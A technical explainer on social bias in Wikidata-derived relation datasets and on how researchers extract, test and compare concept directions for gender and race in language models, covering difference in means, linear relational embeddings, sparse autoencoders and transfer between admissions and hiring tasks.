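The factual relations can carry bias even if every triple in them is true. Nearly 60% of the examples in these relations have a person as the subject, with relations such as mother, occupation, native language and instrument played. Hernandez and colleagues don't break these people down by gender or nationality, so the published counts don't show how balanced the CounterFact and Wikidata selections are. Recent figures are available for Wikidata as a whole.

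*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) analysed the 6.5 million people in Wikidata on 6 August 2026. Women were 28.71% of those whose gender Wikidata records. They were 11.2% of physicists, 14.8% of computer scientists and 81.4% of nurses. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of citizenship statements but have 14% of the world's population. Of the birthplaces Kronk could classify, 2.48% were rural, compared with a global baseline of 27.4%.

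*Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, cites an earlier count that put women at less than 22%. The rise since then may be smaller than it looks, because about a fifth of the people in Kronk's data have no recorded gender, and women make up only 23% if those people stay in the total. Coverage has changed more in some fields. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) discusses research showing that female biology professors are now more likely than male ones to have a Wikipedia biography.

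The details editors leave blank can mislead even more than the people they leave out. Only 0.23% of the people in Kronk's data have a recorded sexual orientation, and about three-quarters of those are not heterosexual, presumably because editors rarely record the majority case. Ethnicity is recorded for 1.2%, and the most common entry is African American. An auditor who treated these entries as a sample of the population would get a very distorted picture of it.

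Wikidata's editors seem more responsible for some gaps in its data than for others. According to Ripoll and colleagues, the gender gap seems to come mostly from society or from the sources that editors use, and one study found men and women represented at similar rates within selected professions. But Western artists have about four times as many statements as non-Western artists, a difference that the number and notability of the artists don't explain.

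The cause of the imbalance matters for fixing Wikidata, but it doesn't change how the imbalance affects a fitted direction. If nearly nine in ten physicists on a list are men, the average of their activations will include part of the model's representation of men. The resulting direction for "physicist" may then partly represent "male", even though every entry on the list is correct.

### What embeddings learn from a knowledge graph

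There is older evidence that a program can acquire stereotypes from true triples alone. A knowledge graph is a database, such as Wikidata, whose triples form a network of things joined by relations. A knowledge graph embedding gives each thing and each relation a vector, and training adjusts the vectors so that true triples score higher than false ones. *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of social bias in such embeddings. It used vectors of 200 numbers and made 1,000 false triples for every true one by replacing the subject or object with a random one.

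They first tried comparing a man with a woman by subtracting Michelle Obama's embedding score for each profession from Barack Obama's. "Military commander" came out among the 20 most female professions, although Wikidata had 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones. Scores for individuals depend too much on the other triples about them.

Fisher and colleagues therefore took one person at a time and moved that person's vector slightly, so that the score for "male" rose and the score for "female" fell. They then measured how the score for each profession changed and averaged the change over everyone in the graph. On Wikidata they used a simple scoring rule called TransE, which adds the relation's vector to the person's vector and takes the dot product with the object's vector. With this rule, the change in a person's score for "nurse" works out as:

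change = 0.01 × (**male** − **female**) · **nurse**

The words in bold are vectors, and 0.01 is the size of the step. The person's own vector cancels out, so the result is the same for everybody and averaging makes no difference. Although Fisher and colleagues had argued that the distance-based tests for word embeddings don't suit knowledge graphs, their measure in this simple case is very close to the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used when they projected occupations onto the difference between "she" and "he".

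Banker (0.121) and engineer (0.103) were among the 20 most male professions, and homekeeper (0.120) and nurse (0.108) among the 20 most female. The scores broadly followed the number of men and women in each profession, but "priest" scored only 0.089 even though Wikidata's priests were more heavily male than its bankers. Fisher and colleagues couldn't identify the reason, since any triple about these people might have contributed.

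Another of their puzzles has a simpler explanation. When they compared ethnicities, "publisher" came out as more Jewish than African American, although Wikidata listed 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. But it listed only 1,588 Jewish people in total, against 16,280 African Americans, so about 1% of the Jewish people were publishers, compared with 0.11% of the African Americans. Raw counts mislead here for the same reason that raw co-occurrence counts do. The embedding seems to have learned the difference in rates, which may reflect whom Wikidata's editors chose to include, or whose ethnicity they chose to record, more than who works in publishing.

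Fisher and colleagues point out that balancing the data does not always work. For example, there are no female US presidents to add. Later researchers, including Fisher in a second study, mostly tried to debias the embeddings instead. They had to choose the relations to debias by hand, so what counted as a problem depended on their own assumptions. *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (Keidar, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) uses numerical measures of bias to flag relations automatically and leaves people to decide what to do with them. The survey *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022) traces bias further back, to the volunteers who contribute triples, the categories that designers draw up and the software that extracts triples from text.

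### Guessing from names

A language model can also give a true answer for a biased reason. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) examined LAMA, a test that turns triples into sentences with a missing word, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". BERT correctly answered "French" for Marais, a French actor, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, and "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez. Its answers were apparently based on how each name sounds, which happened to give the right language for Marais.

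To measure how much this strategy contributed to BERT's score, Poerner and colleagues removed the questions that the strategy could answer. They first deleted questions where the subject's name contains the answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch. Then, for seven relations about people, they prompted BERT for the language, city or country where each part of the person's name is common. If the right answer was among the top three predictions for either part, they deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

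The smaller version of BERT answered 29.2% of the questions correctly before filtering, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after the second. Most of the fall therefore came from names like Apple Watch, and only about two points came from the names of people. These figures are averages over all the relations in the test, but the second filter applied to only seven of them, so its effect on those seven must have been larger.

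Poerner and colleagues tested whether the deleted questions were simply easier for any model. They replaced each name in BERT's input with a vector for the person or thing itself, derived from Wikipedia, so that the model could not use the name's spelling. Deleting the questions barely changed this version's score, which fell from 29.1% to 28.2%. Guessing from names is therefore a good explanation for much of the original model's drop.

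Later results agree. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists several models with added factual knowledge, which also score lower on the filtered questions. K-Adapter, for example, drops from 29.1% to 23.0% on the larger part of the test. *BERT-kNN* (2020), which gave BERT a search component, concludes that BERT's knowledge consists mainly of guesses, since BERT often failed to recall facts that the search found in Wikipedia, which BERT had been trained on. This conclusion is probably too strong for today's far larger models, but they can still use names in the same way.

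The Relations dataset treats this kind of association inconsistently. It classes name and birthplace, which links a name to a country, as a bias relation, but classes a person's native language as a factual one. GPT-J matches about 720 of the 919 native-language examples, and an unknown share of those matches may rest on the same link between names and countries. The model may not represent the two relations separately either, since Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* that maps for different relations overlap heavily.

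Family relations have a similar weakness. In an example from Chanin and colleagues, GPT-J correctly names Clint Eastwood as Sam Eastwood's father, but it gives the same answer for almost any invented person with that surname. Hernandez and colleagues' scoring makes such guesses even more likely to count as correct, because only the first token of the answer has to match, and the 968 different fathers in their dataset share just 400 first tokens.

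Keeping only the matching answers makes the problem worse. Applied to BERT's answers about French actors, this filter would keep Jean Marais but drop Daniel Ceccaldi and Sylvia Lopez. The people left under "French" would have more typically French names than French speakers in general, and a direction fitted to them could be largely a direction for French-sounding names. The test examples pass through the same filter, so the direction could score well despite this mistake. Chanin and colleagues expect their method would work much better without lucky guesses, but they say it is hard to tell whether a model is guessing.

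## How a concept direction is extracted

Researchers extract a concept direction by running a list of examples through the model, recording its activations and computing the direction from them. The simplest method is to compare the average activations of two groups of examples. Other methods use the model's answers or its derivatives. Sparse autoencoders produce directions without anyone choosing a concept first.

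### Difference in means

This method needs two groups of prompts that differ in the concept, such as sentences about men and sentences about women. The researcher records one activation per prompt, usually at the last token, averages the activations within each group, and subtracts one average from the other. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) describes this as the most widely used way to find a direction for steering. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs.

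In an invented example with two dimensions, the average activation is (4, 1) for the sentences about men and (1, 5) for those about women. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, −0.8). If "pilot" has the activation (5, 2), its projection is 5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4. If "nurse" has the activation (2, 4), its projection is 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2.0.

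A word's score should be measured from the direction's neutral point, which isn't zero. The men's average score is 1.6 and the women's is −3.4, so the point halfway between them is −0.9. Measured from there, "pilot", at 1.4, lies 2.3 towards the male end, and "nurse", at −2.0, lies 1.1 towards the female end. By this measure "pilot" is more strongly gendered, although "nurse" is further from zero. The halfway point is only a guess at what the model treats as neutral.

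The bigger weakness is that the direction captures any other average difference between the groups, as with the list of mostly male physicists. Using pairs of sentences that differ only in gender reduces this problem. The method also gives a sentence that only hints at gender as much weight as one about a grandmother.

### Weighting by the model's own answers

In an earlier version of *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey and colleagues proposed a weighted mean difference that addresses both the neutral point and the equal weighting. The method replaces human labels with the model's answers. Each prompt asks which gender a sentence indicates and supplies the start of a reply, such as "The gender mentioned is", so that the next token is likely to be a gender word. A prompt's disparity score is the total probability of female words minus that of male words.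 Prompts scoring above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 form the male group, and the rest count as neutral.

The method subtracts the average neutral activation from all the others. It then takes a weighted average within each gender, using the disparity scores as weights:

**v** = Σ s(**h** − **h₀**) / Σ s

Here **h** is a prompt's activation, **h₀** is the neutral average and s is the disparity score. Suppose **h₀** is (2, 3) and the female group has only two prompts, one at (1, 5) with a score of 0.9 and one at (3, 4) with a score of 0.1. Subtracting **h₀** gives (−1, 2) and (1, 1). Their ordinary average is (0, 1.5), but their average weighted by score is (−0.8, 1.9), much closer to the prompt that the model treats as clearly female. Finally, the method scales the female and male vectors to length 1 and subtracts one from the other.

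This gives one candidate direction for every layer. To choose between them, Cyberey and colleagues checked on new prompts whether each projection had the same sign as the disparity score. They gave more weight to mistakes on strongly gendered prompts and kept the layer with the lowest error.

In eight models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters, projections from the weighted method correlated with the disparity scores at 0.85 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 to 0.96 for difference in means. The gap was widest for Qwen-7B (0.88 against 0.69), where difference in means put some male-leaning sentences on the female side. Two models showed no gap. The comparison somewhat favours the weighted method, because its weights come from disparity scores and it is also evaluated against disparity scores, although on separate prompts.

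A direction found this way reflects how a model answers questions about gender. The model may use a different direction when it ranks job applicants. The method also needs a short list of words that express the concept, which is easy to write for gender but harder for social class.

The neutral point also moved when Cyberey and colleagues switched to Winogenerated, a set of sentences with a missing pronoun. Qwen-1.8B's projections still correlated with its pronoun preferences at 0.82, but most were above zero, including many for sentences where the model preferred "he", so they had to recentre the activations using a third of the new sentences. On unfamiliar text, the order of the projections is therefore more reliable than their sign.

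### Linear relational embeddings

A linear relational embedding (LRE) comes from the model's own calculations instead of a comparison between groups. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it starts from an activation for the subject, **s**, and computes a final activation, **o**, from which it predicts "trumpet". Many layers of complicated arithmetic lie between the two. Hernandez and colleagues call the whole calculation F and approximate it with an affine map, which multiplies **s** by a matrix and adds a fixed vector:

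LRE(**s**) = βW**s** + **b**

The matrix W comes from the Jacobian of F, a table of derivatives that gives how much each number in **o** changes when each number in **s** changes slightly. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the table has nearly 17 million entries. A Jacobian describes F only near one subject, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged the Jacobians for eight subjects to get W. To get the offset **b**, they multiplied each Jacobian by its subject's **s**, subtracted the result from F(**s**), and averaged the eight differences.

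For example, suppose the subjects are single numbers, F(s) = s², and the two example subjects are 2 and 4. The derivatives at these points are 4 and 8, so W, their average, is 6. The offsets are 4 − 4 × 2 = −4 and 16 − 8 × 4 = −16, so b, their average, is −10. For a new subject at 3, the map gives 6 × 3 − 10 = 8, close to the true value of 9. For a subject at 10, it gives 50, but the true value is 100. An LRE can therefore work only if F is nearly straight over the range where the subjects lie.

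The scaling factor β corrects for the averaged Jacobian's underestimate of how much **o** changes from one subject to another. In the four relations for which Hernandez and colleagues give figures, the Jacobian underestimated this change by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly different version of the map as the average answer for the example subjects plus β times an adjustment for the new subject. If β is too small, the map gives close to the average answer for every subject.

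One of the two measures Hernandez and colleagues use to test an LRE is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model have the same most probable first token. For GPT-J, average faithfulness over all relations rose from 43% with β at 1 to 59% with β at 2.25, the value they chose. With β at 0, the map's output doesn't depend on the subject, but it still matched the model 17% of the time. A faithfulness score therefore needs to be compared with the score of a map that always gives the same answer.

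The causality score comes from running the map backwards. To change Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues take the final activation **o′** for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and compute the change in the subject that should produce it:

Δ**s** = W⁻¹(**o′** − **o**)

They add Δ**s** to the activation for Miles Davis and let the model continue. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the most probable next token. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

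### Why the inverse has to be low-rank

The ordinary inverse W⁻¹ works badly. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to output directions, stretching or shrinking each by a factor called a singular value. Inverting the matrix means dividing by the singular values, which greatly magnifies errors when some are tiny.

Suppose the singular values are 2 and 0.01, and the desired change in the output, measured along the output directions, is (1, 0.05). The full inverse gives (1/2, 0.05/0.01) = (0.5, 5). The second entry is now ten times as large as the first, even though the 0.05 it came from may be only noise. A rank-one inverse keeps only the largest singular value and gives (0.5, 0). In practice, researchers keep more than one. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits improved as the rank rose, then got worse as it rose further, and Chanin and colleagues kept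 192 of the 4,096 singular values in Llama 2 7B.

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues found robust linear relational embeddings (LREs) for 48% of the relations they tested, meaning that a linear map matched GPT-J's prediction for more than half of the subjects. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried matched GPT-J on more than 6% of subjects, although GPT-J could name dozens of CEOs correctly. The results also depended on the layer. The map for which sport a person plays worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly, perhaps because later layers discard information about the subject to make room for information about the next word.

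The average causality score was 81%, well above the average faithfulness score, and causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every individual relation. Hernandez and colleagues take this as a sign that even an incomplete approximation can support an edit. But a successful edit is then poor evidence that the map describes how the model normally works, because an approximate change in the right direction may be enough.

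### Turning the map into a concept direction

An LRE describes a whole relation, while an auditor usually wants a direction for one concept, such as "occupation held by women". Chanin and colleagues obtain one, called a linear relational concept (LRC), by applying the low-rank inverse W† to the object's activation:

**v** = average of W†(**o** − **b**), scaled to length 1

The researcher averages over the training examples that share the object. For the relation between occupations and gender, this produces separate directions for "man" and "woman" rather than a single line between them. To classify a new occupation, the researcher takes the dot product of its activation with each direction and picks the gender with the larger result.

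Chanin and colleagues also changed the LRE by averaging over all the object's tokens, to distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton", and by taking the object's activation from layer 21 of Llama 2 7B instead of the final layer. They compared the modified LRE with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between groups, and with the plain average of the subjects' activations for each object.

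| Method (Llama 2 7B) | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LRC with the final layer and first token only | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Average activation | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy over the SVM came from changing the layer and tokens, since inverting something close to the original LRE scored only 0.74. The lead shrinks to two to four points when each test example counts equally, instead of each relation, so the method's advantage must be larger on relations with fewer test examples. On GPT-J, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the SVM was more accurate in two of the five random splits.

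The causality scores aren't comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues. Chanin and colleagues edit the subject at every layer instead of one, and they count an edit as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both.

When they fitted the LRE on a single example, accuracy was 0.31 if the example had the same object as the concept and 0.69 if it had a different object, a result they found puzzling. The algebra suggests a possible reason. With one example, **b** equals **o₁** − W**s₁**. If that example is also the one used for "France", then **o** − **b** is W**s₁**, and the "France" direction is a filtered copy of one French city's activation. Fitting on an example from Japan instead adds the term W†(**o** − **o₁**), which contains what separates France from Japan. For gender, this would mean fitting the map on occupations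 from both sides of the stereotype.

LRCs fail when the subject's activation doesn't contain the information. Some knowledge seems to enter at the end of the prompt instead, and this method doesn't examine activations there. The choice of layer also involves a trade-off, since directions from earlier layers changed Llama 2's answers more reliably, while those from later layers classified subjects better.

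### The attribute lens

Researchers can also use an LRE to inspect a model's activations. Hernandez and colleagues apply the map for one relation to the activations at any layer and word, then convert the result into probabilities for the next token, a method they call the attribute lens. While GPT-J processed "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports produced basketball and the lens for universities produced Princeton. Both are correct for Bradley, a senator who had played basketball professionally.

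To test whether the lens could recover facts missing from a model's output, they wrote 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. The lens, applied to the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. When the prompts instead stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly, the true answer ranked first 3% of the time in GPT-J's predictions and 63% of the time with the lens.

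This is encouraging for audits of assistants that avoid stating stereotypes. But a model misled by its prompt differs from one whose training has changed its answers, and a method that works for capitals may not work for stereotypes. A lens for gender would also give its most probable word for any activation, even one unrelated to gender.

### Which relations are linear

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the LRE measurements on OLMo 3 7B for 28 relations, including three of the seven about bias.

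| Relation | Average subjects per object | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Name and religion | 6.2 | 0.97 |
| Name and birthplace | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| Person's native language | 30.6 | 0.92 |
| Country and capital | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Name and gender | 9.5 | 0.53 |
| Person's father | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Company and CEO | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The scores are somewhat too high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored. Even so, the result for gender is poor. If the names were evenly split by gender, a map that gave every name the same gender would score about as well.

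They argue that linearity depends mostly on the subject, not the relation. For each subject, they computed derivatives with the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and recorded how highly the result ranked the model's eventual answer. This score contains no information about the relation, yet it correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo 3 and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. An attribute seems easier to read linearly when the subject's activation encodes it prominently. Gender may be an exception, since a model can encode it well even when it isn't what a name is known for.

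How well a map works also depends on the number of possible answers. It can do well by elimination when there are only a few, but it almost always fails when there are hundreds, as with fathers or CEOs. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, studied the related task of identifying which relation a sentence expresses. They also found that the range of possible objects helps predict how well a linear classifier performs.

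Some faithfulness scores are misleading. OLMo 3's maps for presidents' birth and election years first scored a perfect 1.00 because both the map and the model were predicting the space before the number. After a correction, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. For people's universities, the model's answer was only the word "University" for 54 of 91 subjects.

Rohweder and colleagues also replaced the W in the map for capitals with the W for largest cities, keeping the offset. The map produced 12 of 22 capitals with either W, while the offset alone produced none. So W may depend little on the particular relation, and a direction obtained by inverting it could include much that other relations share.

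A failed LRE doesn't prove that a relation isn't linear. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers to reproduce a model's answers to questions about a sentence, using only the activation for the sentence. On an agreement score with a maximum of 1, the classifiers reached 0.9 or more for tense and truthfulness in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For the language of the sentence, they scored 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. LREs came close to these classifiers only on truthfulness. The comparison was uneven, because the classifiers learned from thousands of sentences and an LRE uses a handful, but it shows that LREs can miss linear structure. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also used trained classifiers and found linearly readable attributes in all five models and all five categories of subject it tested.

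One study seems to contradict the results for fathers and CEOs. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that one-to-one relations are the most linear. They looked for a matrix that sends related pairs of words to zero and unrelated pairs away from zero. Relations between word forms had no error in any of their three models, while encyclopedic relations had errors of about 0.46.

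The perfect scores probably result from how the test works. In the oldest model, GloVe, each pair of words is a list of 600 numbers, and a typical word-form relation had between 100 and 200 pairs. There is always a matrix that sends so few lists to zero, and in a one-to-one relation it would almost never send an unrelated pair to zero, so random word vectors would probably pass too.

### Sparse autoencoder features

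All the methods so far require someone to choose the concept in advance, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists among the known problems of reading concepts with classifiers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on many activations from one layer, does not require this choice. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero value by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Researchers train the SAE to rebuild each activation accurately with few active features.

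If two of the learned directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), an SAE could rewrite the activation (5, 4) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0), with every other feature at zero. Each feature is meant to stand for one recognisable concept. Individual numbers in an activation usually don't, because one number can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents SAEs as a remedy for this.

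Researchers label features after finding them, typically by reading the passages on which a feature is most active and describing what those passages have in common. A label such as "female pronouns" is therefore a hypothesis about the feature. Because the features are found before they are labeled, this method could reveal associations that no auditor thought to look for.

An SAE may not have a feature for a protected attribute, however. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used SAEs at four layers to look for features that differed between Black and other mortgage applicants, after controlling for credit score, income, loan size and county. It found none related to race, even though steering the same model showed that demographic information affected its credit decisions. An auditor who relied on the SAEs alone would have wrongly cleared the model. The demographic information may have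 been spread over many features, or the SAEs, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it.

SAEs also lose part of the activation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. The average cosine between the original and rebuilt activations was 0.89, which leaves about a fifth of the squared length unexplained.

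### Reading a concept versus using it

A classifier can find a concept in a model's activations even if the concept has no effect on the model's answer. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second is always 1 for women and 0 for men. If the next layer computes a credit decision from the first number alone, a classifier could read gender perfectly from the second number, but changing that number would not affect the decision. The model might use the second number only to choose a pronoun later.

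*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two more reasons for caution. A classifier may be detecting something correlated with the concept, such as word frequency when the concept is part of speech. A flexible enough classifier can also fit noise and score well when the activations contain no relevant information. Researchers check for memorisation with control tasks, which give each word a random label. If the classifier learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence that the activations represent the concept.

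Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses the concept, because control tasks don't show this. One approach is to remove the direction from the activations and measure how much the model's performance changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces this approach to 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues. LREs have a small advantage because they come from derivatives of the model's output, so they at least describe something that affects an answer. But that answer is to a prompt about the relation, such as a doctor's gender, not to the question of whether to hire the doctor.

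*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) found that a direction can identify a concept reliably even when edits along it usually fail. The paper extended LRCs to hierarchies, such as a golfer being a kind of athlete, and tested the directions on branches of each hierarchy that had been left out of training. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right parent for 80% of organisms, but edits along them succeeded only 12% of the time. For people, the figures were 85% and 25%. The same kind of edit succeeded for 69% of people in Llama 3.2 3B, so the method itself doesn't explain the low rates in Qwen3 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded 56% of the time with the real directions and 0.14% with random directions of the same length. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may use the concept in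 a form that the edit didn't change.

Tiwari and colleagues studied the direction of a classifier that predicts whether Gemma 2 9B will answer "True" or "False" when instructed to deceive. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with this direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists, and 22 of the top 200.

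They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists (shared features) flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked highly only for the classifier and 1% for random ones. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27%. This is partly expected because they had picked the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. The gap was also smaller when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest (12.2% against 8.5%).

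Alignment is misleading partly because it ignores how active a feature is. The activation (5, 4) in the earlier example was the sum of 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and 2 × (1, 0). On the gender direction (0.6, −0.8), the feature (1, 0) has an alignment of 0.6 and the feature (0.6, 0.8) only −0.28. But their contributions to the projection are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and 5 × −0.28 = −1.4, so the less aligned feature has the larger effect. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by activity as well as alignment, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as removing the 16 best-aligned features.

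## Whether directions concentrate and transfer biased associations

A concept direction would save an auditor a lot of work if it applied beyond the examples used to find it. Concentration is the claim that one direction captures many separate stereotypes, so the direction that separates nurses from engineers would also separate "gentle" from "aggressive". Transfer is the claim that a direction fitted on one dataset or task carries the same associations in another, so a race direction found in university admissions would also affect hiring.

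To test concentration, a researcher fits a direction or map to one stereotype, applies it to others, and compares the result with that of a map that always gives the same answer. To test transfer, the researcher changes the dataset or task and compares the fitted direction with a random one. *CogBias* (2026), which studied cognitive biases, shows why the random direction is needed. Directions fitted to one family of biases had very similar effects on the other families, with an average correlation of 0.89. Directions at right angles to the fitted ones did about as well, so the models were probably reacting to the disturbance itself rather than showing transfer.

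### Applying one relation's map to another

Christ and colleagues tested concentration using linear relational embeddings (LREs), affine maps from a subject's activation to an object. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and recorded how often it produced the right object, a procedure they call cross-evaluation. They counted an object as right if it matched the dataset, not the model's own answer, so a high score on a gender relation means the map reproduces the dataset's stereotypes.

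Most maps for the 47 relations in the original dataset worked best on their own relation, although a few scored above 0.7 on another. Because these relations have little in common, Christ and colleagues built an extended set of 79 relations that overlap more. In GPT-J, the maps for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics were largely interchangeable. Each scored about 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation map beat the characteristic map on characteristics. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B also had groups of interchangeable maps.

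Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps are property extractors. Suppose the activations for "nurse" and "gentle" both contain some signal for "female". A map fitted to occupations turns that signal into the word "woman", and it can do the same for "gentle" because this step isn't specific to occupations. Similarly, the maps for a city's country and a name's likely birthplace both extract the property of country.

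If this is right, a map that an auditor fits to occupations responds to anything that gives a word a gendered signal. Its output for "nurse" may reflect associations with caring or with nursing degrees as well as with the occupation itself. One map could screen for many stereotypes at once, but it couldn't show which of them produced a given score. An edit made with the map might also change associations that the auditor never tested.

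Models' answers also suggest that gender associations spread easily from a scene to the person in it. *Guilt by Association* (2026) asked nine models to guess the gender of a person in a short scene. When the scene merely contained something associated with women, the models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a control scene. Averaged over all the concepts tested, the shift caused by a concept's presence was 73% as large as the shift when the prompt linked the concept to the person directly. A person's score on a gender direction might therefore partly reflect the surrounding text, although this experiment didn't measure activations.

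The score of 0.65 is modest, because a map that always gave the same gender would score at least 0.5. Three maps that all favored the same answer would also look interchangeable, even if none of them extracted anything. The lists are short, so one or two words could account for the occupation map's advantage.

Maps can also be interchangeable even when they represent different relations. The map from a word to its first letter also works for finding superlatives, probably because "brightest" begins with the same token as "bright". The map from a chip to its company and the map from a theorem to its mathematician work on each other's subjects, apparently because both copy a name from the subject.

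### How far the sharing goes

The gender relations that Christ and colleagues studied formed two groups, not the single group they expected. One contains occupations, degrees and characteristics, and the other contains the genders of authors, scientists, actors, athletes and fictional characters. Every recorded answer was "man" or "woman", so the wording of the answers can't explain the split. The gender of a named person and the stereotyped gender of a role seem to need different maps, at least in GPT-J. Names are much easier to label than stereotypes, but an auditor who fitted a map to names might miss the stereotypes about jobs.

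The six relations about age shared nothing, but this is weak evidence against a common age direction because the relations have very different answers. The answer is "lamb" for a sheep, "young" for an intern and a year for a president's birth. A map that produces the names of young animals would fail on interns even if the model used one age direction for both. For the same reason, a gender map's failure on religion doesn't show that the model represents gender and religion separately.

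Some editing experiments hint that changing a model to reduce one bias can also affect others. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) switched off neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, and found that neurons chosen for age or gender also shifted religion scores in Salamandra-2B, a small model. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also found religion the most affected when researchers tried to reduce other biases. But it used StereoSet, which has far fewer examples for religion than for race, so small changes move the religion score a lot.

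Christ and colleagues also tried to generate all the maps from a single tensor network, a compact model that builds each map from shared parts. Networks with fewer than a million numbers did better than 47 separate maps with about 788 million in total, which averaged 0.41. The comparison is uneven because the networks were trained on the recorded answers, while each separate map came from eight examples. But the networks also beat small maps trained separately on the same objective, so the maps probably have a lot in common.

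This shared structure didn't help much with new relations. When a network generated maps for 20 relations left out of its training, it beat a constant answer on 15. But it succeeded only where the training set contained a relation so similar that the two maps were already interchangeable. With arithmetic relations such as "plus 6", however, it averaged 0.96 on those it hadn't seen. Concentration within one property therefore doesn't guarantee transfer to a new one.

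### Finding a race subspace

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tests transfer between decisions about people. The admissions task gives a model the name of a university and an applicant's name, grades, and numbers of clubs and recommendation letters. The hiring task gives it a job role and the applicant's name, experience, degree and number of referrals. The model answers yes or no. The profiles don't mention race, but each name suggests that the applicant is Asian, Black, Latino or White.

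Both small models tested were biased. Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. Llama 3.2 3B hired 83% of applicants with Asian names and 50% of those with White names.

To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan gave each profile a name from each of four groups in turn and compared the model's four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the profiles. A profile that the model accepts for two groups and rejects for two scores 50, and one with four identical decisions scores 0. Because a model that rejects everyone would also score 0, Nguyen and Tan report changes in the acceptance rate as well. Asking Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score on admissions from 13.5 to 19.6, and some other instructions made it reject nearly every applicant.

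They then used a method called distributed alignment search to look for a race subspace, a set of directions that together represent race. The method takes two profiles with different grades, such as one for Scott and one for Deandre. It replaces the part of Scott's activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the matching part of Deandre's. If Scott's activation is (4, 1), Deandre's is (2, 5), and the candidate subspace is the second dimension, the result is (4, 5). Training adjusts the subspace so that, as often as possible, the model gives the answer it would give for Scott's profile with only the name changed to Deandre.

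The edited Gemma model gave the intended answer in up to 85% of admissions tests and 84% of hiring tests. Llama's best result was about 72%. Because Nguyen and Tan balanced the intended answers, guessing would be right about half the time. These results are good evidence that the subspaces affect the decisions.

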